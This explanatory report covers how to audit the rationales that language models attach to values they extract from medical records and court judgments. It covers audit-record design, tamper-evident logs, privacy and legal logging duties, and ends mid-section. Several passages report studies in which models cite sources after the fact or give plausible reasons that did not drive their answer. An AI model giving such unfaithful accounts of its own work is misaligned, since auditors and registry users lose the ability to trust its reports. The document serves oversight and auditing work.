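# Auditing the rationales that language models give when they extract information for high-stakes use

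## What rationales are and what an auditor can ask of them

Information extraction turns free text into entries in predefined fields. For example, doctors describe a patient's cancer in notes and scan reports, and a cancer registry records the tumour site, stage and date in separate columns. Trained staff have long done this manually, with some help from hand-written rules and small classifiers. Large language models now do part of the work on medical records, trial reports and court judgments, and many developers have the model state a reason for each entry. The entry is the value, and the stated reason is the rationale. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a value will usually start with its rationale.

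### From document to database field

Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, ran a fairly typical pipeline on the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The median patient had 202 reports, and models get worse at finding information in very long inputs, so they kept only five types of report, dated from 60 days before the diagnosis to a year after it. They gave the model these reports with instructions that described each registry field, listed its allowed codes and included the coding rules that human registrars use. The instructions also required the model to write its output in a fixed structure, with the field's name and number, the coded value, and an explanation of the decision. A program then parsed the output into fields, fixed a few common formatting mistakes, and counted anything outside the allowed codes as an error.

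Software can catch malformed output of this kind. Some models returned a code's definition instead of the code, or nothing at all, and one failed to produce the required structure in roughly a quarter of its attempts. Software that checks only the format misses wrong values that are correctly formatted. The best of the five models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached F1 scores of about 0.8 (F1 combines the share of a model's entries that are right with the share of right entries that it finds) on fields with few codes, such as cancer stage, and got exact dates right about 55% of the time. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) lists some persistent difficulties: models misread negation and uncertainty, attach a fact to the wrong person, or miss that two terms mean the same thing.

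Mistakes like these are harmful in a database because the people who use it rarely go back to the original text. US registries must record more than 1.9 million new cancer cases a year, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, and health officials and researchers work from the database entries. Some of those entries are already incomplete. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of 1,260 lung cancer patients at one Atlanta centre had a missing or unknown registry entry for metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body. They warn that such gaps carry over into every later use of the data.

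A trial-screening system selects patients by the same field. A false "no" can put someone forward for a trial that excludes metastatic disease, and a false "yes" can drop a patient before any doctor looks at the case. Balaji and colleagues would use the model only to narrow down what a person reviews. This limit is sensible, but it protects a wrongly included patient better than one the model has already filtered out. Legal databases are prone to a different error, because a judgment sets out both sides' arguments before it gives the court's view. A pipeline that records a losing argument as the holding will send lawyers to the wrong precedent.

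### Three forms of rationale for a three-line note

Take an invented clinical note, written in the week of the patient's diagnosis:

1. "CT shows multiple liver lesions consistent with metastases"
2. "Assessment: stage IV colon cancer"
3. "Father had metastatic prostate cancer"

The field is "metastatic disease at diagnosis", and the correct value is yes. Line 1 gives good reason for that value. So does line 2, because stage IV means that a colon cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. Line 3 is about somebody else.

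*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) surveyed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them produced by human annotators, and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. The same categories also apply to explanations that models generate.

A highlight, or quotation, copies part of the document word for word, such as line 1 of this note. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect a highlight to be short and to be enough to support the value without the rest of the text. A stricter standard, comprehensiveness, requires all the evidence, which here means lines 1 and 2.

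Some extracted values are hard to support with a quotation. A model can quote a sentence showing that a patient has metastases, but it has nothing to quote when a note never mentions them. When Balaji and colleagues prepared their reference labels, annotators had to read a whole note before they could label it negative, so they marked no passages at all. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, used fields with three values, yes, no and not documented, where "no" requires an explicit denial, which a model can quote. But the distinction between "no" and "not documented" was hard to apply. Murin ran three differently worded prompts over the same hospital notes, and most of the disagreement between their results disappeared once those two values counted as one.

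A free-text rationale gives a reason in the model's own words, such as "the scan shows spread to the liver, and stage IV means distant spread". It can draw on knowledge that the document lacks. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, the task is to decide whether a dog running on a race track contradicts a statement that the dog is running around its yard. The explanation is that race tracks are not usually in people's yards, which the source text doesn't say. Free text can therefore express more than quotation, but an auditor can't confirm everything in it by searching the document.

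Structured steps break the reason into parts with a fixed form or order. Here they could be a finding (liver lesions), its interpretation (metastases), a coding rule (distant spread counts as metastatic disease) and the value (yes). A reasoning trace (also called chain-of-thought) is the steps a model writes before giving a value. It can look much like structured steps, but it often has no prescribed form.

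Pipelines can mix all three. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes from health records and explains each prediction factor by factor. Each factor has a summary, an exact quotation with a pointer to its source note, brief reasoning, and a score for how far the evidence raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Wiegreffe and Marasović also report an objection that the word "rationale" can suggest a human-like intent behind the output. The word need not imply intent. A rationale is text that a model produced when a developer asked for a reason, and it takes investigation to establish whether anything in the model's computation corresponds to that text.

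### Four questions

An auditor who opens the record for the three-line note can ask four things about the rationale:

1. Is the quoted passage in the source?
2. Does it support the value?
3. Does the same rationale come back on a second run?
4. Did what it cites play a part in producing the value?

Suppose the pipeline wrote "yes" and quoted line 3. The quote is valid because it appears word for word in the note, so a string search will pass it. But it doesn't support the answer, because the father's cancer is no reason to record metastases in the patient. A check of values alone would miss this fault, since "yes" happens to be correct. If the pipeline had quoted only "metastatic prostate cancer", the quote would still be valid, and a hurried reader might well accept it.

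A passage supports a value when it gives good reason for the value. What counts as good reason depends partly on the field's coding rules. Line 1 has the phrase "consistent with", and Balaji and colleagues' annotators accepted "hepatic lesions consistent with metastatic spread" as enough for a positive label. The US registry manual, SEER's *Summary Stage 2018 Coding Manual v3.3* (2025), also lists "consistent with" among the terms that registrars should read as involvement. If the radiologist had written "suspicious" instead, registrars following the manual would still read it as involvement, but Balaji and colleagues' annotators would have labelled the finding negative unless something confirmed it. Both treat "worrisome" as insufficient. The manual's list is a last resort for records with no definite statement, and the physician's own description and choice of treatment take priority over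 it. An auditor therefore needs the coding rules as well as the note.

A model can quote its source accurately without the quotations fully supporting its claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines and required a verbatim quotation for each claim. A judge model, meaning a language model that rates another model's output, then decided whether the quotations fully supported each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model reached 78.3% full support. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's other claims were partially supported, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. The sections therefore contained most of the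 evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. The gap may well be smaller in extraction, since a bare "yes" is easier to support with a quotation than a sentence with several details.

To answer the question about a second run, an auditor processes the same note repeatedly and measures run-to-run stability. Suppose two runs both write yes, but the first quotes line 1 and the second quotes line 2, and both quotations support the answer. Neither record is wrong, but each holds one of at least two reasons that the pipeline could have given, and the auditor should know that before treating line 1 as *the* reason. It would be more worrying if the runs alternated between line 1 and line 3.

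Now suppose the pipeline quotes line 1 on every run. The quotation is valid, supports the value, and recurs. The model may still have answered "yes" because the word "metastatic" occurs in line 3, then chosen line 1 as the best-looking passage to quote. The shortcut does no harm for this patient, but if the next patient's note had only the line about the father, it would put a false "yes" in the registry. An auditor would have had no warning of this from the first patient's record.

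### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For extraction, that process is the computation that produced the value. A rationale that quotes line 1 is highly plausible, but its faithfulness depends on that computation, which a reader of the note can't see.

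In their main example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on a false account of where the prediction came from. They also argue that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If that is right, as it seems to be, an oncologist who approves the quotation of line 1 has assessed its plausibility and, with the note open, its support, but the approval is not evidence about the model's computation.

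Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reflects how the model works, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

A plausible citation can mislead in the same way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have used the document, or it may have known the answer from training and attached the document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. In their experiment, up to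 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on small models with a stricter control and got a lower figure, around one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

Repeating an answer consistently doesn't guarantee that the rationale for it is faithful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of them. The other concepts may still have mattered, since the remaining text can be enough to support the same answer, just as line 2 of the three-line note still yields a yes if you delete line 1. They also found that the more consistently a model gave the same answer over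 ten runs, the less often a deletion changed it. This is probably in part because a model that wavers on a question will change its answer more often whatever the deletion removed. Even so, the finding doesn't support treating a stable answer as a sign of a faithful rationale.

A rationale can also be faithful but unsupported. If line 3 produced the yes but doesn't justify it, a rationale that quotes line 3 accurately reports a bad reason, which is very useful to an auditor. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation excludes this case because it requires the document both to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it. An audit should assess the two conditions separately. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found. Asking whether the cited passage played a part is therefore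 asking for less than complete faithfulness, since line 1 may have contributed to the value along with other things that the rationale leaves out.

Some writers assume that a stated reason gives insight into how the model reached its answer. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish a conclusion from the logic that leads to it, then suggest that a model's ability to give reasons lets clinicians resolve disagreements with it and so builds trust. A clinician can check the stated reason against the patient's record, but it remains uncertain whether that reason was behind the recommendation.

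Many papers use "faithful" to mean agreement with the source, which makes these distinctions easy to confuse. Li and colleagues define faithfulness as the support that the patient's record gives to generated claims. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, score "faithful_reasoning" by whether an explanation is true to the input text. Outside medicine, *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) computes faithfulness as the fraction of extracted properties that their references support. In the terms used above, all three measure support. To interpret a faithfulness score, a reader needs to know what the researchers compared. If they compared the rationale with the document, they measured support, and even a score of 100% would not show whether any of the cited passages affected the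 output.

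## Deciding what the pipeline must record

An auditor can answer the four questions about a rationale only if the pipeline stored enough information when it ran. Anything missing may be impossible to recover later, because hospitals amend notes, developers rewrite prompts and providers retire models. The audit record is everything stored about one extraction that lets a third party examine it later. The third party might be a registry's quality officer, a regulator, or a researcher who finds an odd value three years later and has never met the pipeline's developers.

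The easiest way to choose which fields to record is to start from what an auditor has to do: find the source passage, see the instructions, identify the model, rerun the case, and see who changed the value. A field that helps with none of these tasks can probably be left out, since every extra copy of a patient's text is a privacy risk.

### From the auditor's tasks to the fields

Character offsets show the auditor which passage a quotation refers to when the same words occur more than once. They give the start and end of the passage, counted from zero, with the end position just after the last character. In the three-line note, the word "cancer" occurs at 86–92, about the patient, and again at 124–130, about the father.

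Offsets only work on the exact text in which the pipeline counted them. If another system saves the note with Windows line endings, which are two characters instead of one, everything from line 2 onwards shifts, and positions 59–92 stop at "colon cance". The record therefore needs the document's version and its hash. A hash is a short string computed from a text. In practice, any change to the text changes the hash, so an auditor who recomputes it and gets a match has the right text.

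The record should also show which parts of the document reached the model. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025), in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, split 16 articles into 3,208 overlapping chunks, scored each chunk against the review's inclusion criteria, and passed only those that cleared a cut-off to a language model. The cut-off for each article was the 85th percentile of its scores or 0.4, whichever was higher. In one representative article, 11.7% of the chunks cleared it. When such a pipeline misses a passage, the auditor has to know whether the model overlooked it or never received it. Their system logs the passages, scores and rationales that led to inclusion. To investigate a wrong exclusion, an auditor would also want the rejected chunks' scores and the cut-off.

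The instructions include the full prompt and the schema, which defines the fields and their allowed values. They also include the coding rules, which can determine whether a word like "suspicious" justifies a "yes". In *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) propose that every run log the versions of the model, prompt, schema and any retrieved reference texts, plus the decoding settings, input identifiers, check results and human edits. The list is sensible, but it is part of an example workflow, and they don't report a trial of it.

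The record should identify the model by its exact snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the weights. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health*, also ask for the quantization (how far the numerical precision of the weights was reduced), the hardware, the decoding parameters, and whether the pipeline processed notes in batches or one at a time. Even the last few can affect the output. Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each response, which is worth storing but is weak evidence. Sugihara and colleagues report experiments in which responses with the same fingerprint differed and responses with different fingerprints were the same.

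Recording the sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and the random seed, lets someone repeat the run under the same conditions, though the result may differ. The raw output is the model's response before any program has parsed it. If the provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the record should label it as a summary.

The pipeline must record who made each human edit, when they made it, and what it replaced. Chen and colleagues propose storing each correction as a structured patch linked to the original evidence passage. If a correction overwrites the original value, it erases the record of the pipeline's mistake, and anyone who later measures accuracy from the database will count the reviewer's correction as the model's own answer.

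### A complete record for the three-line note

Take the earlier case in which the pipeline writes "yes" and quotes line 3, which passes the automatic checks. The next day a registrar notices the mistake and replaces the quotation with line 1, leaving the value alone. The record could look like this, with invented names and shortened, made-up hashes:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | ext-0417; 2 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
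| Document | note 88213, version 1; 130 characters; hash 5b1f…c92e |
| Text shown to the model | characters 0–130 (the whole note) |
| Field and schema | metastatic disease at diagnosis; schema 2.3; allowed values: yes, no, not documented |
| Coding rules | SEER summary stage manual, v3.3, extract 12 |
| Full prompt | template met-07: "Decide whether the patient had metastatic disease at diagnosis. Follow the coding rules below. Answer yes, no or not documented, and copy one passage from the note that supports the answer. Return JSON with the keys value and quote." Then extract 12, then the note |
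| Model | example-model-2026-09-14; fingerprint fp_31c8 |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0; seed 7; limit of 300 tokens |
| Pipeline code | version 1.8.2 |
| Raw output | {"value": "yes", "quote": "Father had metastatic prostate cancer"} |
| Parsed value | yes |
| Evidence offsets | 93–130 |
| Checks | valid JSON: pass; allowed value: pass; quote appears word for word in the note: pass |
| Human edit | 3 December 2026, 10:42:31 UTC; R. Okafor, registrar; evidence 93–130 replaced by 0–58; value unchanged; reason: "family history" |
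| Log entries | extraction: entry 417, hash a90d…14b7; edit: entry 431, hash 77e2…f05c |

An auditor with this record can open the note, confirm its hash, read characters 93–130 and see that they don't support the value. If the provider still offers the model, the auditor can also rerun the prompt on it with the same settings.

The database has to keep the model's original rationale as well as the registrar's edit. Line 1 is now the official evidence for this value, and it is good evidence, but the registrar chose it. If the database kept only the corrected version, a later reader would mistake line 1 for the model's reason.

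### How a record fails

Keeping only the parsed value is the most damaging shortcut. Suppose the model is asked whether a patient has metastases and answers "Not documented", but the parser reads only the first two letters and records "no". The registry now holds an explicit denial of metastases that neither the doctor nor the model made. An auditor who had the raw output would find the fault in a minute. Otherwise the entry looks like a model error, and the developer may spend a week rewriting a prompt that was fine. Saha and Edgcomb let a program change only formatting. It may trim spaces or change capitals, but turning "Simple Schizophrenia" into "schizophrenia" changes the diagnosis.

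The model name in a record can also stop identifying the model that was used. Providers often offer an alias, such as "example-model-latest", which points to whichever snapshot is current. Suppose the alias points to the September snapshot in December and to a new one by March. An auditor who re-runs a December "yes" case in April and gets "no" can't tell whether the new model caused the difference or the old one would sometimes have answered "no" too. Records from before and after the switch carry the same model name, so a jump in the share of "yes" values could easily be mistaken for a change in the patients. Editing a prompt template without renaming the file causes the same problem.

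Recording the dated snapshot shows which model produced an output but doesn't keep that model available. Once a provider retires a snapshot, outsiders can't run it. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights for as long as it likes, which is an advantage where records must stay open to challenge for years.

### Evidence linking, output validation and behaviour logging

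In their review of clinical extraction models, Sugihara and colleagues describe three mechanisms that together would produce much of this record. One of these, evidence linking, attaches each extracted item to its source text. In their example, the phrase "3.2 cm mass in the left lung" is linked to its exact character offsets or a sentence identifier.

Output validation runs after the model has answered. For data in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, a validator checks that the required fields are present, and a terminology check verifies that the medical codes are used correctly. A hospital can add its own rules, such as requiring a treatment plan with every malignant diagnosis. Failing such a rule is only a reason to review the case, since some patients decline treatment. The record should therefore keep each check's result separately instead of a single overall "pass".

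Behaviour logging stores prompts, model and version identifiers, token counts, timestamps and raw outputs. The review suggests that institutions running open models can write these records to tamper-evident storage.

According to the review, open models are easier to audit in all three respects. Vendors' source-span fields can be coarse, their validation often runs on their own servers without detailed logs for the customer, and their usage logs vary in detail and retention. But a hospital that uses a hosted model still has the note, the prompt and the response, so it can compute the offsets, run the checks and write the log itself. It must rely on the vendor, however, to learn what changed in the model and when.

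Sugihara and colleagues present the three mechanisms as ways to build explainability into a pipeline, and they take explainability to include a demonstrable understanding of how a model arrives at its outputs. The mechanisms don't provide that understanding. The record above has all three, but the model may still have answered "yes" because of line 2.

### What chained hashes can reveal

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly rewrite it. Chained hashes make rewriting detectable, because each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

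h₁ = H(r₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, ‖ joins two strings, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose someone wants to hide the mistake in entry 417 and changes its quotation from line 3 to line 1. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person replaces that hash too, entry 418 fails verification, because its hash was computed from the old one. The person therefore has to recompute the hash of every later entry as well.

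Someone who controls the whole log can make that repair in seconds. The chain only protects against insiders if the pipeline regularly deposits the latest hash somewhere they can't alter it, such as with an outside auditor or a timestamping service. A rewritten log then won't match the deposited hash. Insiders can still change new entries without being detected if they do so before the next deposit.

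A match means that the entries are the same as they were at the time of the deposit, but they may have been false or incomplete from the start. For example, an operator could run a case five times and log only the run with the best-looking rationale. Writing each request to the log before sending it to the model helps, since an abandoned run then leaves a request with no response, but an operator who can bypass the logging software can bypass this too. A mismatch proves that something changed, but it doesn't identify who changed it, and the auditor needs a backup to restore the original. The chain also preserves whatever rationale the model gave, even if the model made it up afterwards.

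### Full logs and patient privacy

The more complete the log, the more patient text it contains. The evidence field is particularly revealing because it holds a copy of the specific sentence with the diagnosis, where engineers and auditors can read it. For the three-line note, it also holds a fact about the father, who isn't the patient and may not know the note mentions him.

For psychiatric notes, Saha and Edgcomb recommend running the model inside the institution so that no text goes to an outside company. They point out that US records of substance use treatment have their own federal confidentiality rules on top of HIPAA, the general health privacy law. Running the model locally addresses disclosure to vendors but still leaves a second copy of the note in the hospital's own log.

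Chen and colleagues list further controls, including de-identification, data minimisation, encryption in transit and role-based access. De-identification interferes with evidence linking because replacing a patient's name with "[NAME]" usually shifts the offset of every later character. A pipeline can avoid this by replacing names with masks of the same length, or by de-identifying the note first, counting offsets in that version and storing its hash.

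Data minimisation probably helps the most. Most of a prompt is the same for every patient, so the pipeline can store the template once and refer to the note by its identifier, version, hash and offsets. The note stays in the hospital's record system under the usual access rules, and an auditor with permission can reconstruct the prompt. This works only if the hospital keeps every version of the note that the model read. The raw output still contains quotations from the note, and free-text rationales may contain more, so it belongs in a separate store with fewer readers.

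Deletion is harder to reconcile with a chained log. If a hospital has to erase a patient's text and the chain was computed over that text, the erasure looks like tampering. The usual remedy is to chain only a hash of the text and keep the text elsewhere. But a short value is easy to guess from a plain hash, since anyone can hash "yes", "no" and "not documented" and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the hospital deletes the string along with the text. After the deletion, the chain still verifies, but auditors can no longer check that piece of evidence.

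### Legal duties on logs and on explanations

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logs and for explanations, and as of December 2026 the logging rules don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including some in the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

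Many extraction pipelines may not count as high-risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't cover medical devices or systems that profile people, so a developer can't assume it applies. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

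Article 12, one of three articles that concern logs, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces with the new dates, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention prompts, quotations or rationales, so a pipeline could comply with a much less detailed record than the one above.

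Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets a similar six-month minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*). Six months is very short for a cancer registry, whose entries researchers may use for decades. Keeping the logs longer needs its own justification, because the AI Act does not affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as the Omnibus confirms.

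*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the model to state a reason for each value. A quotation stored beside a database field could help a deployer write the explanation, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself. Medical devices that are high-risk only through Annex I fall outside the article.

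Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the right it gives depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

In the United States, the closest thing to a logging duty for drug trial data is the Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, change or delete records, and it forbids changes that obscure earlier content. If the three-line record fell under this regulation, the registrar could not replace the quotation of line 3 without keeping the original.

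The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug and biological product submissions covers how to judge whether a model is credible for a particular use. The agency asks the company to define the question and the model's role in answering it, and to assess risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then plans, carries out and documents tests to match that risk. FDA guidance isn't binding, and in this draft the agency doesn't ask for a stated reason with each extracted value.

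## Choosing how the model states its reasons

In the sample record, the developer asked the model for a value and then one quotation. The developer could instead have asked for free text or structured steps, put the reason before the value, or had a second model write the reason. These choices affect what an auditor can find out later, and some also affect the values.

### What each form offers an auditor

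A quotation is the easiest form of rationale to check. A program can search for it in the note, and a registrar can judge in a few seconds whether one sentence supports "yes". But a quotation doesn't show how the model interpreted the text, and when the value is "not documented", the model has nothing to quote.

A free-text rationale can include the missing step, or a statement that the note never mentions metastases. But the reviewer then has to check each statement against the note and against medical knowledge. A hurried reviewer may approve a wrong inference because a fluent sentence combines it with a correct fact.

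Structured steps help an auditor locate a fault. If the finding, the interpretation and the coding rule for the three-line note are all correct but the value is "no", the auditor knows that the last step went wrong. The main drawback is that somebody has to design a template for each field and revise it when the coding rules change.

A reasoning trace can include alternatives that the other forms leave out, such as a line 3 that the model considers and rejects. It is also by far the longest form, too long for anyone to read for every entry in a registry. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the customer pays for all of them.

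### Value first or rationale first

A language model generates text from left to right, and it computes each token from the text so far. Write x for the note and instructions, v for the value and r for the rationale. The two possible orders are:

Value first: v from p(v | x), then r from p(r | x, v)

Rationale first: r from p(r | x), then v from p(v | x, r)

In the value-first order, the model writes the value v before the rationale r, so r can't have influenced v. The value can influence the rationale, however, because the model writes r as a continuation of text that already contains v. In the rationale-first order, r is part of the input when the model produces v and may have affected it.

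The sample record used the value-first layout, and the model quoted line 3, the one about the father:

> Answer yes, no or not documented, and copy one passage from the note that supports the answer. Return JSON with the keys value and quote.
>
> {"value": "yes", "quote": "Father had metastatic prostate cancer"}

A rationale-first version needs only small changes:

> Copy the one passage from the note that bears most directly on the question, or write "none". Then answer yes, no or not documented. Return JSON with the keys quote and value, in that order.
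>
> {"quote": "CT shows multiple liver lesions consistent with metastases", "value": "yes"}

The option to write "none" is important. If a note contained only the line about the father and the prompt demanded a passage, the model would probably copy that line. "Metastatic prostate cancer" would then come right before the answer and could lead the model to give a wrong value. If the model quoted the line after answering, the quotation would only make the record worse.

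An auditor needs the raw output to tell whether the model gave the rationale or the value first. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of keys, and some software sorts them alphabetically when it saves a record. Sorting puts "quote" before "value", so an output that gave the value first could look as if it gave the rationale first.

The words of a rationale can contribute to the value only if the model writes them first. Even then they may have no effect, because the model may already have been certain to answer "yes". A rationale written second may still be accurate about the computation, since the same internal processing may have produced both the value and the choice of quotation.

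Putting evidence before the value can also make the value more accurate. When *MedicalBench* (2026) turned retrieved evidence into short statements and added them to the prompt, GPT-5's F1 score on medical concept extraction rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The paper's example, "The note describes a low hemoglobin level, which indicates anemia", nearly states the answer, so part of the gain probably comes from the interpretation in the statements. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) compared several ways of asking for reasoning about how two entities in a sentence are related. Building the reasoning into the output format worked best in nearly all configurations, and a fixed reasoning template without examples added very little.

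### Reasoning before the visible output

Reasoning models complicate this, because they generate a reasoning trace before the visible output begins. With h for that trace, the value-first layout becomes:

h from p(h | x), then v from p(v | x, h), then r from p(r | x, h, v)

The value now follows a long piece of written reasoning, h, even though the visible rationale still comes last. The rationale-first layout is also less useful now. The model may have settled on "yes" in h because of line 3, then quoted line 1 in the visible rationale. An auditor who sees the quotation before the value can therefore no longer assume that the model chose the quotation before deciding.

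A developer can avoid the problem by turning the hidden reasoning off, if the model allows it. OpenAI offers a "none" setting for GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, developers can turn the reasoning off in Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject the request. If the reasoning stays on, the question is how much of it the customer can store.

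| Provider and model | Reasoning text available | Sent by default? | Also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | summary | no | encrypted reasoning, token count |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | summary | no | encrypted reasoning |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | summary, sometimes empty | no | encrypted signature, token count |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | the reasoning, in its own field | yes | downloadable weights |

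The Google entries come from Google's *Gemini thinking* and the Kimi entries from Moonshot AI's *use thinking models*. OpenAI's guide still uses GPT-5.5 as its main example, so a developer who uses a GPT-6 model should check that model's own page. Kimi's hosted service puts the reasoning in a field called reasoning_content, which always arrives before the answer. An institution that runs the weights on its own machines sees every token the model produces. For this reason, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host these open-weight models can return the raw trace, which OpenAI's own service doesn't offer.

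These policies have changed in less time than a typical database stays in use. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary unless the customer made a special arrangement. According to the current guide, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. A "reasoning" column that a hospital has filled since early 2025 could therefore hold full reasoning in its older rows, summaries in later ones, and nothing after an upgrade to a model that omits summaries by default.

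Summaries can also be missing when the customer has asked for them. Google sends none if the model did too little reasoning to summarise. OpenAI's o3 sometimes left them out, particularly when the request included tools, as confirmed by a reply describing the company's internal position in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. The pipeline should record "requested, not returned" in such cases, so that nobody assumes the model didn't reason.

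### What a summary is evidence of

At Anthropic, a second model summarizes the reasoning of the model that the customer called, and the first model never receives the summary. The summary therefore can't have influenced the extracted value, although the reasoning it describes may have. It is evidence that the first model generated some reasoning and that the second described it in these words, but the customer can't compare the summary with the reasoning.

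Even so, a summary can be useful, mostly when it points to a problem. If it mentions the father's cancer as a reason for "yes", the auditor has a good lead, since the summarising model is unlikely to have invented that. But the father's cancer may still have featured in the full trace if the summary mentions only the liver lesions, because summaries leave things out. Experiments are needed to test whether even a full trace reflects the model's computation.

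The encrypted reasoning is of little use to an auditor. It lets the model continue a conversation, but the customer can't read it. *Preserved thinking* says Anthropic encrypts reasoning to stop others from training rival models on it, so auditors seem unlikely to get access soon. On Fable 5.2 and some other recent models, only the account that created an encrypted block, or one linked to it, can use the block. Anthropic also warns that these blocks can contain private information. For an extraction that takes a single call, a hospital would be storing patient data it can't inspect and gaining almost nothing. The token count is more useful to store because it contains no patient text, and a count of zero shows that no hidden reasoning came before the visible output.

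Asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning in the answer does not reliably get round these limits. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises against prompts that tell the model to "echo, transcribe, or explain its internal reasoning", because they can trigger a refusal. If the developer has set up automatic fallback, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An extraction prompt that ends with "explain how you reached this answer" could therefore fill part of a database with another model's values, so the record needs to name the model that answered. It is safer to ask for the passage that supports the value and the coding rule that applies, because those questions are about the document and an auditor can check the answers.

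### Does asking for reasons make the values worse?

Asking a model for its rationale first can change the values it extracts, and the largest study of clinical text suggests that this often makes them worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, ran 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations, and the eight types of task included extraction, classification, question answering and summarisation. Each model did every task under two prompts, one that asked for only the final answer and one that added a brief instruction to work step by step first.

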